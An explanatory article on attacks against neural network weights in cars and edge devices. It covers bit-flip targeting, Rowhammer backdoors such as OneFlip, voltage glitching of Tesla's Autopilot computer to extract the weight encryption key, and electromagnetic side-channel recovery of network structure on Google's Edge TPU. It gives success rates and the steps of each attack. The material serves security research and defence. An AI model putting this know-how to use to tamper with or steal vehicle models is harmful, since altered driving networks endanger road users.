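# Theft of and tampering with neural network weights in AI-controlled vehicles and other automated systems

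## What weights are, how many a driving model has, and how an attacker could reach them

Neural networks now steer, brake or plan routes in many cars, delivery robots and drones. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training on examples gradually adjusts these numbers. The surrounding code does little more than multiply and add, so the weights determine whether a vehicle brakes in response to a given camera image.

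An attacker who copies the weights obtains the product of an expensive training run and can study it for weaknesses at leisure. An attacker could also alter the weights to change how the vehicle behaves on the road, without touching its ordinary software. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks, in some cases on real vehicle computers and in others only in simulation. To judge how much a demonstration proves, a reader needs to know what a weight does, how a computer stores it, how many weights a vehicle carries and who can access the file.

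### From camera image to steering wheel

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. *NeuroAttack* (2020), a study of bit flips in neural networks, defines a basic neuron as one that receives input signals multiplied by weights. The neuron adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero.

Suppose that a neuron has three inputs, the brightness of three neighbouring patches of a road image on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the patches measure 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose also that training has settled on the weights 0.75, −0.5 and 0.25. The output is then:

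0.75 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45

A bright first patch raises the output, a bright second patch lowers it, and the third has little effect. A neuron like this might respond to the edge of a painted lane line, where light paint meets dark asphalt, even though no engineer wrote a rule for it. Most neurons also add a learned constant, the bias, which is also a parameter; here it is zero. A real network arranges neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

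The path from a network's output to the car's controls is easiest to follow in openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver assistance system. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks. The first turns images from a wide and a narrow camera into a compact description of the scene. The second takes the descriptions from the last two seconds and outputs a desired curvature for the car's path and a desired acceleration. Other software converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands, which travel over the CAN bus, the shared wiring on which a car's control units exchange messages.

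Older versions had more steps in between. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly used version 0.8.9. In that version, the network estimated lane geometry, the position of the car ahead and the car's own future path, and separate planners for steering and speed used those estimates. By *openpilot 0.11*, the lane lines were used only for display. Not every function has changed in this way. When *openpilot 0.10* was released, the driving mode named Chill still controlled speed with an older, classical rule for following the car ahead.

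With fewer processing steps, there are fewer hand-written rules to catch an error from a damaged weight before it affects the driving. Zhao and colleagues point out that the last layers compute physical quantities such as distance and speed by plain multiplication and addition, which cannot mask an error from an earlier layer. After the model runs, openpilot's safety checks still provide some protection by comparing values with fixed thresholds. These checks can stop an absurd command, but a wrong command of ordinary size would pass.

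### How a computer stores a weight

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The traditional format for neural networks uses 32 of them: one for the sign (s), eight for the exponent (e), which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 for the mantissa (m), which supplies the finer digits. Except for a few reserved patterns, the value is:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2⁽ᵉ⁻¹²⁷⁾ × (1 + m / 2²³)

The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 0, its stored exponent is 126 (01111110 in binary), and its mantissa supplies the 0.5 in 1.5. A bit flip changes a single stored 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, and its effect varies greatly depending on which bit changes. The last column below gives the output of the neuron above after each flip in its first weight.

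| Bit that flips | New weight | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.75000006 | 0.45000005 |
| Second-highest mantissa bit | 0.875 | 0.55 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 | 0 (the sum is negative) |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.5 × 10³⁸ | about 2 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the highest exponent bit, as in the last row, can make almost any weight in a network enormous, because that bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2 in magnitude and trained weights are mostly far smaller than 2. Such a large change also has drawbacks for an attacker, since a value of 10³⁸ is easy to detect with a range test and may crash the computation. The smaller change from 0.75 to 1.5 still more than doubles the neuron's output, and the new value looks like an ordinary weight.

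Zhao and colleagues searched openpilot's network for the most harmful bit flips and found that nearly all of them were in sign and exponent bits. They then confined the search to the upper 16 bits of each weight.

Vehicles often use shorter formats, which save memory and time. Zhao and colleagues report that openpilot 0.10.3 stores its weights in 16 bits, where earlier versions used 32. *tensorrt vad*, an open driving model, uses both by default, running its image-processing part in 16 bits and its planning part in 32. The usual 16-bit format has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.75 in this format gives 49,152, which is still ruinously large. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format and shortens the mantissa to seven, so the same flip again gives about 2.5 × 10³⁸.

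Eight-bit formats, common on embedded chips, usually store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, with no exponent. The network multiplies this number by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 1/128, the number 96 represents 0.75. Flipping its highest bit gives −32, or −0.25, and flipping the next bit instead gives 32, or 0.25. No flip in the whole number can move the weight outside the range from −1 to just under 1. The shared scale is more vulnerable, because it is often a floating-point number and a flip there alters every weight that depends on it.

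*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compares formats by the expected squared error after random bit flips. For a single random flip in the weight 0.75, that error is about 2 × 10⁷⁵ in the 32-bit format, about 150 million in the usual 16-bit format and about 0.17 in the 8-bit one. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which fixed-point weights, commonly 8-bit integers, were more robust to single flips than floating-point ones. It also cites a finding that, in networks with such shortened weights, those close to zero are the most sensitive. This is because flipping the highest bit moves a weight near zero to the edge of the range.

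According to *From Arithmetic to Logic*, the damage depends on the number format and also on how many inputs each neuron has, how many weights are zero, whether the neuron's function caps its output, and how many layers follow. An error in one layer may fade in later layers, add up roughly in proportion to the number of those layers, or grow.

Flipping random bits in a network's weights usually does little harm, so an attacker who can change only a few bits has to choose them well. *NeuroAttack* tested a four-layer network with about two million 8-bit parameters and a smaller image network, and performance fell only after a very large number of random flips.

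### How many weights a vehicle carries

Published weight counts for driving models range from tens of millions to tens of billions. The openpilot model that runs on comma.ai's windscreen device has about 33 million weights. The company's largest driving model has one billion and needs a desktop graphics card, which sits in the passenger footwell or under a seat. *openpilot 0.11* describes a larger network, with two billion weights, but it only generates simulated driving for training.

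Some carmakers use larger models. XPENG, a Chinese manufacturer, says it has installed a driving model with a "parameter scale of billions" in its cars. KrASIA's *China's automakers race toward large AI models for assisted driving* gives a figure of at least seven billion parameters for the company's then-upcoming in-car model. Because a car's computer has limited memory and bandwidth, XPENG distils that model from a larger one in the cloud, training the small network to imitate the large one.

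NVIDIA follows the same plan with Alpamayo, a family of open driving models. *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 8.2 billion parameters for the part that interprets the scene and 2.3 billion for the part that plots the path. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters; the 32 billion given in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) counts only the part that interprets the scene. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes both as teacher models that stay in the cloud while developers distil smaller student models from them to run in vehicles. The company expects the first production cars with such student models around late 2026 or early 2027.

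To convert a count into storage, multiply it by the bits per weight and divide by eight billion to get gigabytes:

| Model | Where it runs | Weights | Bits, at 16 per weight | Gigabytes at 16 bits | Gigabytes at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, standard device | Car | 33 million | 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| openpilot, with graphics card | Car | 1 billion | 16 billion | 2 | 1 |
| XPENG, 36Kr's figure | Car | 7 billion | 112 billion | 14 | 7 |
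| Alpamayo 1.5 | Cloud | 10.5 billion | 168 billion | 21 | 10.5 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Cloud | 34 billion | 544 billion | 68 | 34 |

These results agree with the models' memory requirements. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 1.5 needs a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and it measured peak memory use of about 76 gigabytes for Alpamayo 2 Super with seven cameras and 16-bit weights. The memory beyond the 68 gigabytes of weights holds images and intermediate results.

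When a carmaker doesn't say how many weights its model has, the memory of the car's computer limits how many it can have, because the weights share that memory with everything else the computer is doing. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues took apart Tesla's driving computers and, in *Glitching AP4*, list 8 gigabytes of working memory per main chip in the 2019 generation and 16 in the 2023 generation. A chip of the newer generation can hold at most about 128 billion bits, and a board, which has two of these chips, can hold about 256 billion if each chip stores entirely different weights. NVIDIA's in-car computer DRIVE AGX Thor has 64 gigabytes, or 512 billion bits. Alpamayo 2 Super would not fit there at 16 bits per weight, but it would at eight.

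SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, an article about an attack on neural network weights, gives a much-repeated figure of "hundreds of billions of bits" per model, which looks high against these numbers. It is several hundred times too high for openpilot's standard model, though it fits the Alpamayo models in the cloud. Among models that actually drive cars, only the largest come near it. Seven billion weights make 112 billion bits at 16 bits each, and would pass 200 billion only in the 32-bit format, which such cars have every reason to avoid. The article also mentions "hundreds of millions" of weights and gives 32 bits as the usual size of each, which would total about 3 to 32 billion bits.

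Two other large figures are easy to misread. The 53 billion that Zhao and colleagues give for a production driver assistance system is the number of possible ways to flip two bits, not the number of bits in storage. In the press release *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, carried by AAP, XPENG claims its chip can run models with 30 billion parameters. That figure is the chip's claimed capacity, not the size of a model in a car.

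### Copying weights and changing them

Theft of weights means copying them. The original stays in place and the car drives as before, so an integrity check, which tests whether stored data still matches the approved version, does not detect the theft. The maker loses a trade secret, and the thief gains white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's structure and exact weights. Tampering means changing the weights, whether by altering a single bit or replacing the whole file. An integrity check can help against tampering if it runs after the change and before the damage.

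Attackers often copy the weights before tampering with them, to learn what to change. Someone who knows the weights of the three-input neuron described earlier can calculate that flipping one bit in the first weight raises the output from 0.45 to 1.05. Without the weights, an attacker has to guess which bit to flip, and even the smallest model in the table has half a billion bits. In their search, Zhao and colleagues ranked weights by size and by how much a small change in each affects the error in the predicted path, and both calculations require the weights. OneFlip is an attack that plants a backdoor using Rowhammer, a way to flip bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring rows very often. Qiang Zeng of George Mason University, who led the work on OneFlip, told SecurityWeek that mounting such an attack without knowing the weights remains an open research problem.

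An attacker does not always have to steal weights to get white-box access. Anyone can download openpilot, and NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super for download under a licence that permits modification and commercial use. The download reveals less about a student model that a carmaker distils from Alpamayo, because the student has different weights. A list of vulnerable bits in the teacher would not show an attacker which bits to target in the student. Testing would be needed to determine whether broader weaknesses carry over from teacher to student.

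Tampering does not always require a prior copy of the weights. Someone who controls training can produce a harmful model directly, without searching for bits to change.

Both differ from a better-known kind of attack, in which the attacker alters the network's input rather than its weights, for instance with stickers on a stop sign or specially crafted changes to an image. An integrity check on the weights will not detect such an attack, because they are still exactly those the maker approved. A doctored sign affects the cars that pass it, while a changed weight stays in memory and is used in the calculation for every camera frame until the computer loads a clean copy.

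The two methods can overlap. Kühnapfel and colleagues write that access to Tesla's system makes it possible to search for such deceptive inputs, so stolen weights can help an attacker who doesn't change them. A backdoor attack uses both methods. The attacker alters the network in advance and later presents a trigger, such as a pattern on a sign, that activates the change.

### The path of a weight file

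A weight file begins on a training server, where the engineers who train the model can read and replace it. An intruder who takes over one of their accounts can do the same. A company that starts from someone else's published model also inherits whatever that file contains, and NVIDIA cautions that copies of Alpamayo from third parties are not official. A change made at this stage can spread to every car that later receives the model. If the maker signs the file without noticing the change, the digital signature (a code, made with a secret key, that shows who approved a file and that it has not changed since) will not reveal it.

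The finished file moves to an update server, which sends it to cars over the air. Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches* describes one such update, in which Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, delivered a revised driving model. Staff who manage releases can reach the file on the server. If the maker rents the server and leaves the file unencrypted, the server's operator can reach it too. Someone who only intercepts the connection should get little. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that a Tesla and the server must each prove their identity to the other before they exchange data. An attacker who could replace the file and sign it would have the same reach as one on the training server.

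In the car, the file is kept in permanent storage. Many more people can access it there, including anyone who has the computer in hand, such as the owner, a mechanic, a thief, or a researcher who buys the board second-hand. An intruder who breaks into the car's software remotely may reach the same storage. Copying the storage of one car can be enough to steal a model that a whole fleet uses, but changing it affects only that car.

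When the system starts, it loads the weights into working memory. According to Zhao and colleagues, openpilot's weights stay there for as long as the network runs. Another program on the same computer may be able to read or alter them, depending on how well the system isolates programs from one another. Rowhammer attacks need such a program, and SecurityWeek quotes Zeng's own caution that getting one onto the same physical machine "may be difficult to achieve". He was referring to cloud servers shared by several customers, and to desktops or phones whose browsers run an outsider's code. If a driving computer runs only its maker's software, an attacker would have to break into it before running a program there. Cosmic radiation and low supply voltage can also flip bits in working memory by accident, so a flipped bit is not always the result of an attack.

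At the last stage, the weights pass into the processor that does the multiplications. An outsider needs the hardware, measuring equipment and considerable skill to extract them from it. Tesla tries to make this the only place in the car where readable weights exist. Its computer receives the weights encrypted and decrypts them inside the neural processor's protected memory.

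## Tesla's Autopilot computer: encrypted weights and how researchers reached the key

comma.ai publishes the weights of its driving model. Tesla keeps those of Autopilot, its driver assistance system, secret, and the most detailed public account of how it does so comes from people who broke in. In *Glitching AP4*, a set of conference slides, Kühnapfel and colleagues describe the inside of Hardware 4, the Autopilot computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. Most of the team worked at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). Hardware 4, also called AI4, is still the computer in new Teslas, according to ETN's *Joko tämä piiri tekee Teslasta täysautomaattisen?*, a Finnish article on the company's chips.

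Each of the computer's two main chips contains several processors. A security processor checks the software the others will run. A safety processor handles the key to the weights, among other tasks. General-purpose processors run Linux and the Autopilot software, and a neural processor does the network's multiplications.

### How the weights reach the neural processor

The car downloads the weight file encrypted with a secret number called the weight encryption key. Someone who intercepts the download or copies the file from the car's storage can't use it without this key, so Tesla has to guard only one short key instead of a large file.

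The car has to get the key from Tesla. To protect it in transit, Tesla's server wraps the key, or encrypts it so that only one particular chip can decrypt it. The server uses the elliptic curve integrated encryption scheme, a standard method in which the server and the chip arrive at a shared secret without sending it.

Small numbers show the principle. Suppose that everyone knows the numbers 23 and 5, and that the chip holds the secret number 7. The chip publishes the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The server picks a temporary secret, 3, and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder:

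Chip: 10⁷ mod 23 = 14

Server: 17³ mod 23 = 14

Both sides now have 14 and can use it to encrypt and decrypt the weight key. An eavesdropper sees only 17 and 10 and would have to work out one of the two secrets. That is easy with numbers this small but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for today's computers with numbers as large as those in real systems. Because the shared secret depends on a number inside one chip, a thief who copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped key from a car cannot decrypt them on another computer.

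The server also signs the message that carries the wrapped key. The safety processor checks this signature with Tesla's public key, which is part of the car's firmware. Without this check, an impostor could give the car a key of their own, and perhaps weights encrypted with it.

After decrypting the weight key, the computer encrypts it again with a key specific to its chip, adds a code that would reveal any change, and saves the result in flash memory. Like the original message, the saved key can't be used in another car.

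When Autopilot needs the network, the computer loads the encrypted weights into a protected part of memory reserved for the neural processor and decrypts them there. Kühnapfel and colleagues write that the decrypted weights never leave this memory. Even an intruder with full administrator rights on Linux should therefore find only encrypted weights. The protected memory would not, however, stop someone from measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions as it calculates.

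Tesla also encrypts the computer's permanent storage, with a separate key that the chip derives from a random number during set-up. This protects camera recordings and software. The older Autopilot computers with NVIDIA chips had unencrypted storage.

All these steps depend on the security and safety processors running Tesla's own software. A modified program on the safety processor could unwrap the weight key in the normal way and pass it to an outsider. Secure boot, which checks each piece of software during start-up before letting it run, has to keep such a program from starting.

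### How a drop in voltage defeats secure boot

The chip contains a start-up program in read-only memory. It also contains a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of Tesla's root certificate, the file that holds the public key at the top of Tesla's system of signatures. At power-on, the start-up program reads the certificate from flash memory, calculates its hash and compares it with the one in the chip. If they match, the program uses the root certificate to check a second certificate, the second to check a third, and the third to check the first piece of replaceable software. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to Linux. According to VentureBeat and WikiChip, this system in Tesla's 2019 computer is meant to ensure that the chip runs only code that Tesla has signed.

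Everything after the first hash comparison depends on its result. A processor calculates reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage, and a momentary drop can make it store a wrong value or skip an instruction. In voltage glitching, an attacker causes such drops on purpose. Most either do nothing or crash the chip, so the attacker repeats them until one comes at the right moment to make the processor skip the instruction that halts the start-up when the hashes differ. The start-up then continues as though they matched.

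Smartcard makers began protecting their chips against voltage glitching around 2000. Two decades later, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* that it still worked on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip found in the Autopilot computers of 2016 and 2017 and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. The chip had a hidden start-up mode that accepted unsigned code for NVIDIA's own tests. NVIDIA disabled this mode before sale, but a glitch turned it back on. The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges and read out the start-up program and keys that decrypt later stages. Their first search for a working glitch took about eight hours to produce two successes. After they narrowed the search, they got in within ten seconds, and usually within two. They tested the chip in an NVIDIA developer kit, not in a complete Tesla computer.

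The third generation of Tesla's Autopilot computer, from 2019, was the first to use chips Tesla designed itself. Three TU Berlin researchers presented an attack on it in Hamburg on 27 December 2023. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the Chaos Computer Club's announcement of the talk, reports that they gained full administrator rights and extracted software, user data and the unique key that identifies that computer to Tesla's servers. They had bought the board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*.

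The tools were cheap, but the researchers spent several months tuning their circuit before they could load a recovery version of Linux that allowed remote login, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024). They recovered fragments of video from the board but could not read other data, which Tesla had encrypted. Keysight calls the technique the most basic form of fault injection and believes that any professional hardware security laboratory could repeat the result. The company sells security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the later work on Hardware 4 supports it.

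Kühnapfel and colleagues found that their attack on the third generation worked mostly unchanged on the fourth, and they list no new mitigations. They had to remove more components from the board and handle a different file layout. Electrek had earlier reported that Green, a hacker known for taking Tesla computers apart, said the new board had some security improvements, but any such improvements did not stop the voltage glitch.

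On Hardware 4, the researchers replaced Tesla's root certificate in flash memory with their own and disturbed the security processor's power supply while it was checking the certificate. The chip normally rejected the false certificate, but when the disturbance worked, the chip accepted it, and software the researchers had signed passed every later check.

They made 60,083 attempts and succeeded 292 times, with no false positives:

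p = 292 / 60,083 ≈ 0.0049, or one success in about 206 attempts

At their rate of about 33 attempts per second, the series took half an hour, with a success every six seconds on average. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the observed success rate, this chance reaches one half after 142 attempts, or about four seconds, and the chance of a full minute without success is about 1 in 17,000.

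A success rate of half a percent is therefore enough when the chip allows unlimited attempts. Bittner and colleagues point out that a glitch that works 1% of the time, at hundreds of tries per second, is more useful to an attacker than one that works 10% of the time at three tries per second. But the figures for Hardware 4 come from a single chip, and on another the glitch might need different settings or succeed less often. The figures also exclude the time needed to prepare the board.

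### Which keys the researchers could extract

The security processor's software checks the software of the other processors, so by controlling the security processor's start-up, the researchers could also control what the safety processor runs. They list the following keys.

| Key | Purpose | Could the researchers extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Proves the computer's identity to Tesla's servers | Yes |
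| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the network's weights | Yes |
| Storage key | Decrypts the permanent storage | Uncertain; they list it with a question mark |
| The chip's root key and its AES/HMAC key | Protect the saved weight key and help to generate other keys | Apparently not |

The weight encryption key was exposed because the safety processor decrypts it into its ordinary memory, where software on that processor can read it. The chip's own key, by contrast, goes into a key slot, a small store inside the encryption hardware. Software can have the hardware encrypt or decrypt with that key but cannot read it.

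Kühnapfel and colleagues advise designers to use key slots whenever possible. If the weight key had been unwrapped directly into a slot, they could not have read it from the safety processor's memory. An attacker who broke secure boot and controlled the processors might still have made the hardware decrypt data on that one board, so a slot only limits the damage.

Once the weight key has been extracted from the chip, anyone who has it and the matching encrypted file can decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, without Tesla's neural processor or its protected memory. The researchers conclude that voltage glitching threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". They report obtaining the key, but they do not present a decrypted driving network or any measurements of one. They also do not say whether all cars with the same software share one weight key, though a thief would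 need only one key to steal the weights.

### Why encryption does not reveal a changed weight

Encryption keeps weights confidential, so outsiders cannot read them. Integrity is the assurance that nobody has changed them, and a system can have either property without the other.

Take the 8-bit weight 96, which stands for 0.75 when the shared scale is 1/128. A simple kind of cipher combines each bit of the weight with a secret key bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they are the same. An attacker then flips the first bit of the stored result, and the computer decrypts it with the same key bits:

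| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Weight (96) | 01100000 |
| Secret key bits | 10110101 |
| Stored, encrypted weight | 11010101 |
| Stored weight after the attacker's flip | 01010101 |
| Decrypted weight (−32) | 11100000 |

The weight has changed from 0.75 to −0.25. If it is the first weight of the three-input neuron described earlier, the sum falls from 0.45 to −0.35 and the neuron's output becomes 0. The attacker changed the weight without knowing its original value or the key, and decryption ran without an error. Because they did not know the original value, they could not predict how the neuron would respond.

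Other ciphers scramble data in blocks of 16 bytes. In a common arrangement called CBC, which Tesla uses to deliver the weight key, a single flipped bit in the encrypted data turns one decrypted block into random-looking values and flips the corresponding bit in the next block. With 8-bit weights, this would scramble 16 weights and alter one bit of a seventeenth. Kühnapfel and colleagues do not specify which arrangement Tesla uses for the weights. Every pattern of bits is a valid weight in the 8-bit format, so nothing marks the scrambled weights as wrong, and the network calculates with them.

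To detect the change, the computer needs an authentication code, a short tag calculated from the data and a secret. In a toy version, the computer multiplies the stored number by the secret 7, divides by 251 and keeps the remainder. The original bits, read as the number 213, give the tag 236. After the flip, they read as 85 and give 93. The tags differ, so the computer can refuse to load the weight. Real codes use a much stronger calculation. Tesla protects the weight key during delivery with a code called CMAC, built on the AES cipher. A full-length CMAC tag has 128 bits, so a blind guess would succeed about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries.

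The published sources establish that Tesla encrypts the weights, but not whether it also authenticates them. They show that it authenticates the start-up software, the message that delivers the weight key, the saved copy of that key, and both ends of the connection to its servers. Kühnapfel and colleagues found a list of file hashes in the boot firmware, but the files stored alongside it are start-up software and firmware for other components, not weights. Their diagram of weight loading shows the encrypted weights entering protected memory and the computer decrypting them, with no step that checks a signature or tag. A simplified diagram can omit such a step, and some ciphers perform the check as part of decryption, so the diagram does not prove that the weights go unchecked. VentureBeat and WikiChip mention only signed code.

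If Tesla does have such a check, how much it helps against an attacker who has the weight key depends on its design. If the tag depends only on that key, the attacker can decrypt the weights, change them, encrypt them again and calculate a valid new tag. A digital signature is harder to forge because Tesla can keep the private key and put only the public key in the car. An attacker who has defeated secure boot on a board could still replace the public key or remove the check there, but the signature would stop someone who can write to the car's storage and has not broken secure boot. Neither method would detect a bit that flips after the weights are loaded, so catching that requires checks during operation.

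### From an opened board to an altered car

The TU Berlin team had physical access to the Autopilot board and modified it with a soldering iron. They stressed that the attack on the third generation was impractical outside a laboratory, according to Not Tesla App's *Security Risks Exposed after Berlin Researchers Uncover 'Elon Mode' in Teslas*. They have not reported changing any weights, and nobody in these experiments drove a car with an altered network. The attack on Hardware 4 therefore demonstrates a way to steal the weights but not to tamper with them, although an attacker who controls the start-up software may be able to load other weights.

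An attacker taking that route would still face obstacles. A glitch affects only one start-up, and the same checks run again at the next. Bittner and colleagues warn that a small implant on the board could repeat the glitch at every start, as a commercial add-on for the Nintendo Switch games console does, but the TU Berlin team did not report building one for a Tesla. WikiChip describes a safety system in the 2019 computer that compares the driving plans of the two main chips before the car acts on them. If an attacker altered the weights on only one chip, the plans might disagree and expose the change, but the same alteration on both chips could go undetected.

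The best place to stop the attack is the chip itself. Bittner and colleagues recommend circuits that detect a voltage drop and shut the chip down, and start-up code that repeats important checks. At the Hardware 4 success rate of 1 in 206 per comparison, defeating two independent comparisons would take about 42,000 attempts on average, or 21 minutes instead of six seconds. Defeating three would take about three days. In practice, one glitch might upset several checks at once, and a better-tuned one might succeed more often, so Bittner and colleagues advise using detection and repetition together. They do not expect even the combination to rule out every glitch.

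For boards already in use, NVIDIA suggested covering the sensitive parts with resistant epoxy and metal shielding. These slow an attacker down, but someone who needs to open only one device could move the chip to their own board. A software update cannot easily fix the fault in the Tegra X2, because the chip's start-up program is largely fixed at manufacture. Tesla probably has the same problem, since the comparison the researchers defeated also runs from read-only memory.

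NVIDIA repeated the experiment on the Tegra X2, confirmed the weakness and told Bittner and colleagues that its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The TU Berlin researchers also shared their findings on the third-generation Autopilot computer with Tesla, according to *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, a secondary news report by Aussiedlerbote. Halfacree (2024), in *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*, wrote that Tesla had not responded publicly, although it had dealt quickly with the same team's earlier attack on its infotainment computer, which could unlock paid features. The team has since published a peer-reviewed paper, *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025).

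Tesla could add protection against voltage glitches in its next chip, AI5. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the version for Samsung's factories reached the final design stage in July 2026, months after the one for TSMC. Tesla has not published detailed specifications, as ETN notes, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether AI5 detects such glitches. Cars may also have to wait for the chip, because Elon Musk has named humanoid robots and Tesla's training clusters as its first uses, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw Computing Power*.

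### Who should be able to look inside

Kühnapfel and colleagues at TU Berlin argue that the measures that protect Tesla's models from competitors also keep outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. With access, independent experts could also look for privacy violations and for inputs that deceive the network. The researchers warn that the opportunity for such analysis is shrinking.

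A court case over a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed one person and injured another, lends the argument some support. Tesla said it did not have important data about the crash, according to a Washington Post passage quoted by Pixel Envy. The plaintiffs then turned to Green, the hacker who also helped the Berlin team. Working from a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents, he found key data marked for deletion within minutes, according to FlowingData (2025), which quotes the same investigation. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything, ITC.ua reports.

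Official investigators have also depended on manufacturers. Fortune (2018) reported that the US National Transportation Safety Board wanted data from automated vehicles to be "readily available", and that it relied on Uber for the records of a self-driving car that had killed a woman in Arizona.

Tesla has legitimate reasons to keep the computer closed besides protecting its weights from competitors. Access that helps an auditor also helps someone who wants to deceive the network or switch off a safety feature. The TU Berlin team found a hidden driving mode nicknamed "Elon mode" and, according to Not a Tesla App, suggested that exploiting it could unlock paid features and disable some safety functions. Privacy is a reason both to open the computer and to keep it closed, because the researchers could audit how Tesla handles recordings but also found a previous owner's video on a scrapped board.

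Crash investigation conflicts less with protecting the weights than the dispute suggests, because investigators mostly need recordings and logs. Hardware 4 encrypts its storage with a different key from the one for its weights, so Tesla could in principle give investigators the stored data and still withhold the model. Independent testing for deceptive inputs is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because testers need either the weights or a way to run the network on many images of their choice.

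## Copying a model from an edge chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions

Tesla's computer decrypts its weights only inside the neural processor, but the processor must still calculate with the decrypted values. Every calculation moves electric charge, which produces an electromagnetic field. Someone who holds a sensitive probe close to a chip can record this field and try to reconstruct the model from it. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack because the information comes from a physical by-product of the computation. The attack requires no software flaw or decryption key.

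The usual targets are edge chips, which run a network inside a camera, drone or car instead of in a data centre. Their owners can open and measure them for as long as they like. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) adds that such devices often have little tamper resistance and little computing power to spare for defences.

A chip's electromagnetic emissions are strongest when its bits change. Switching a bit between 0 and 1 sends a brief current through the circuit, which creates a small magnetic field, while a bit that keeps its value causes almost none. Over thousands of operations, the emissions form a pattern that depends on the type and size of the network layer being run. The strength of the emissions during a single operation also depends slightly on the numbers being processed. An attacker can therefore try to infer the network's structure from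 the overall pattern, or its weights from the much fainter differences in strength.

### Identifying the layers of a network on a Google chip

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) at North Carolina State University tried to recover the structure of a neural network running on Google's Edge TPU, a small neural-network chip whose internal design Google does not publish. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink from a Coral development board, which contains the chip, scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest signal and recorded the emissions while a network ran.

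The team wanted to find each layer's settings, or hyperparameters. These include the layer's type, its number of neurons or filters, and the function it applies to its sums. A filter is a small group of weights that the network slides across an image. The team counted 5,528 possible combinations of settings for one layer. Two layers allow about 30 million combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 5,528, so nobody could record them all in advance.

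The layers are also hard to identify separately. The team recorded emissions from two networks whose second layers had identical settings but whose first layers had 8 and 32 filters. The second layers gave off very different signals because the larger first layer passed on four times as much data.

The attack identifies the network's layers one at a time, starting with the first. The attacker records the unknown network once, then loads one-layer networks with each of the 5,528 combinations of settings onto the same kind of chip and records those too. The closest match identifies the first layer. The attacker then builds 5,528 two-layer networks that begin with that layer, finds the best match for the second, and continues until the recording ends. Identifying two layers this way takes about 11,000 comparisons, instead of the 30 million needed to test every possible pair. At roughly three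 hours per layer, a 28-layer network takes three and a half days, and the largest network tested, with 242 layers, takes about a month.

The attacker needs physical access to the chip while it runs, control over the network's inputs, and a way to run their own networks on identical hardware.

### What the 99.91% accuracy measures

Across 18 image-processing networks, the attack correctly identified 99.91% of layer settings on average. It made no mistakes in 14 of the networks. In MobileNet V2, it got one of 308 settings wrong, reporting 963 neurons in a layer that has 965, for an accuracy of 99.67%.

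In the tests behind the figure, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess the connections between layers correctly. All but one of the networks have branches, where a layer combines the outputs of two earlier ones. The team could often see that a branch existed but not always where it came from.

The attack did not recover any weights, which Kurian and colleagues list as a limitation. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, is easy to misread on this point. It says the technique can "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy" and quotes Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers, as saying that they used the settings to recreate the working model or "a very close surrogate". The paper does not report how well any copy performed.

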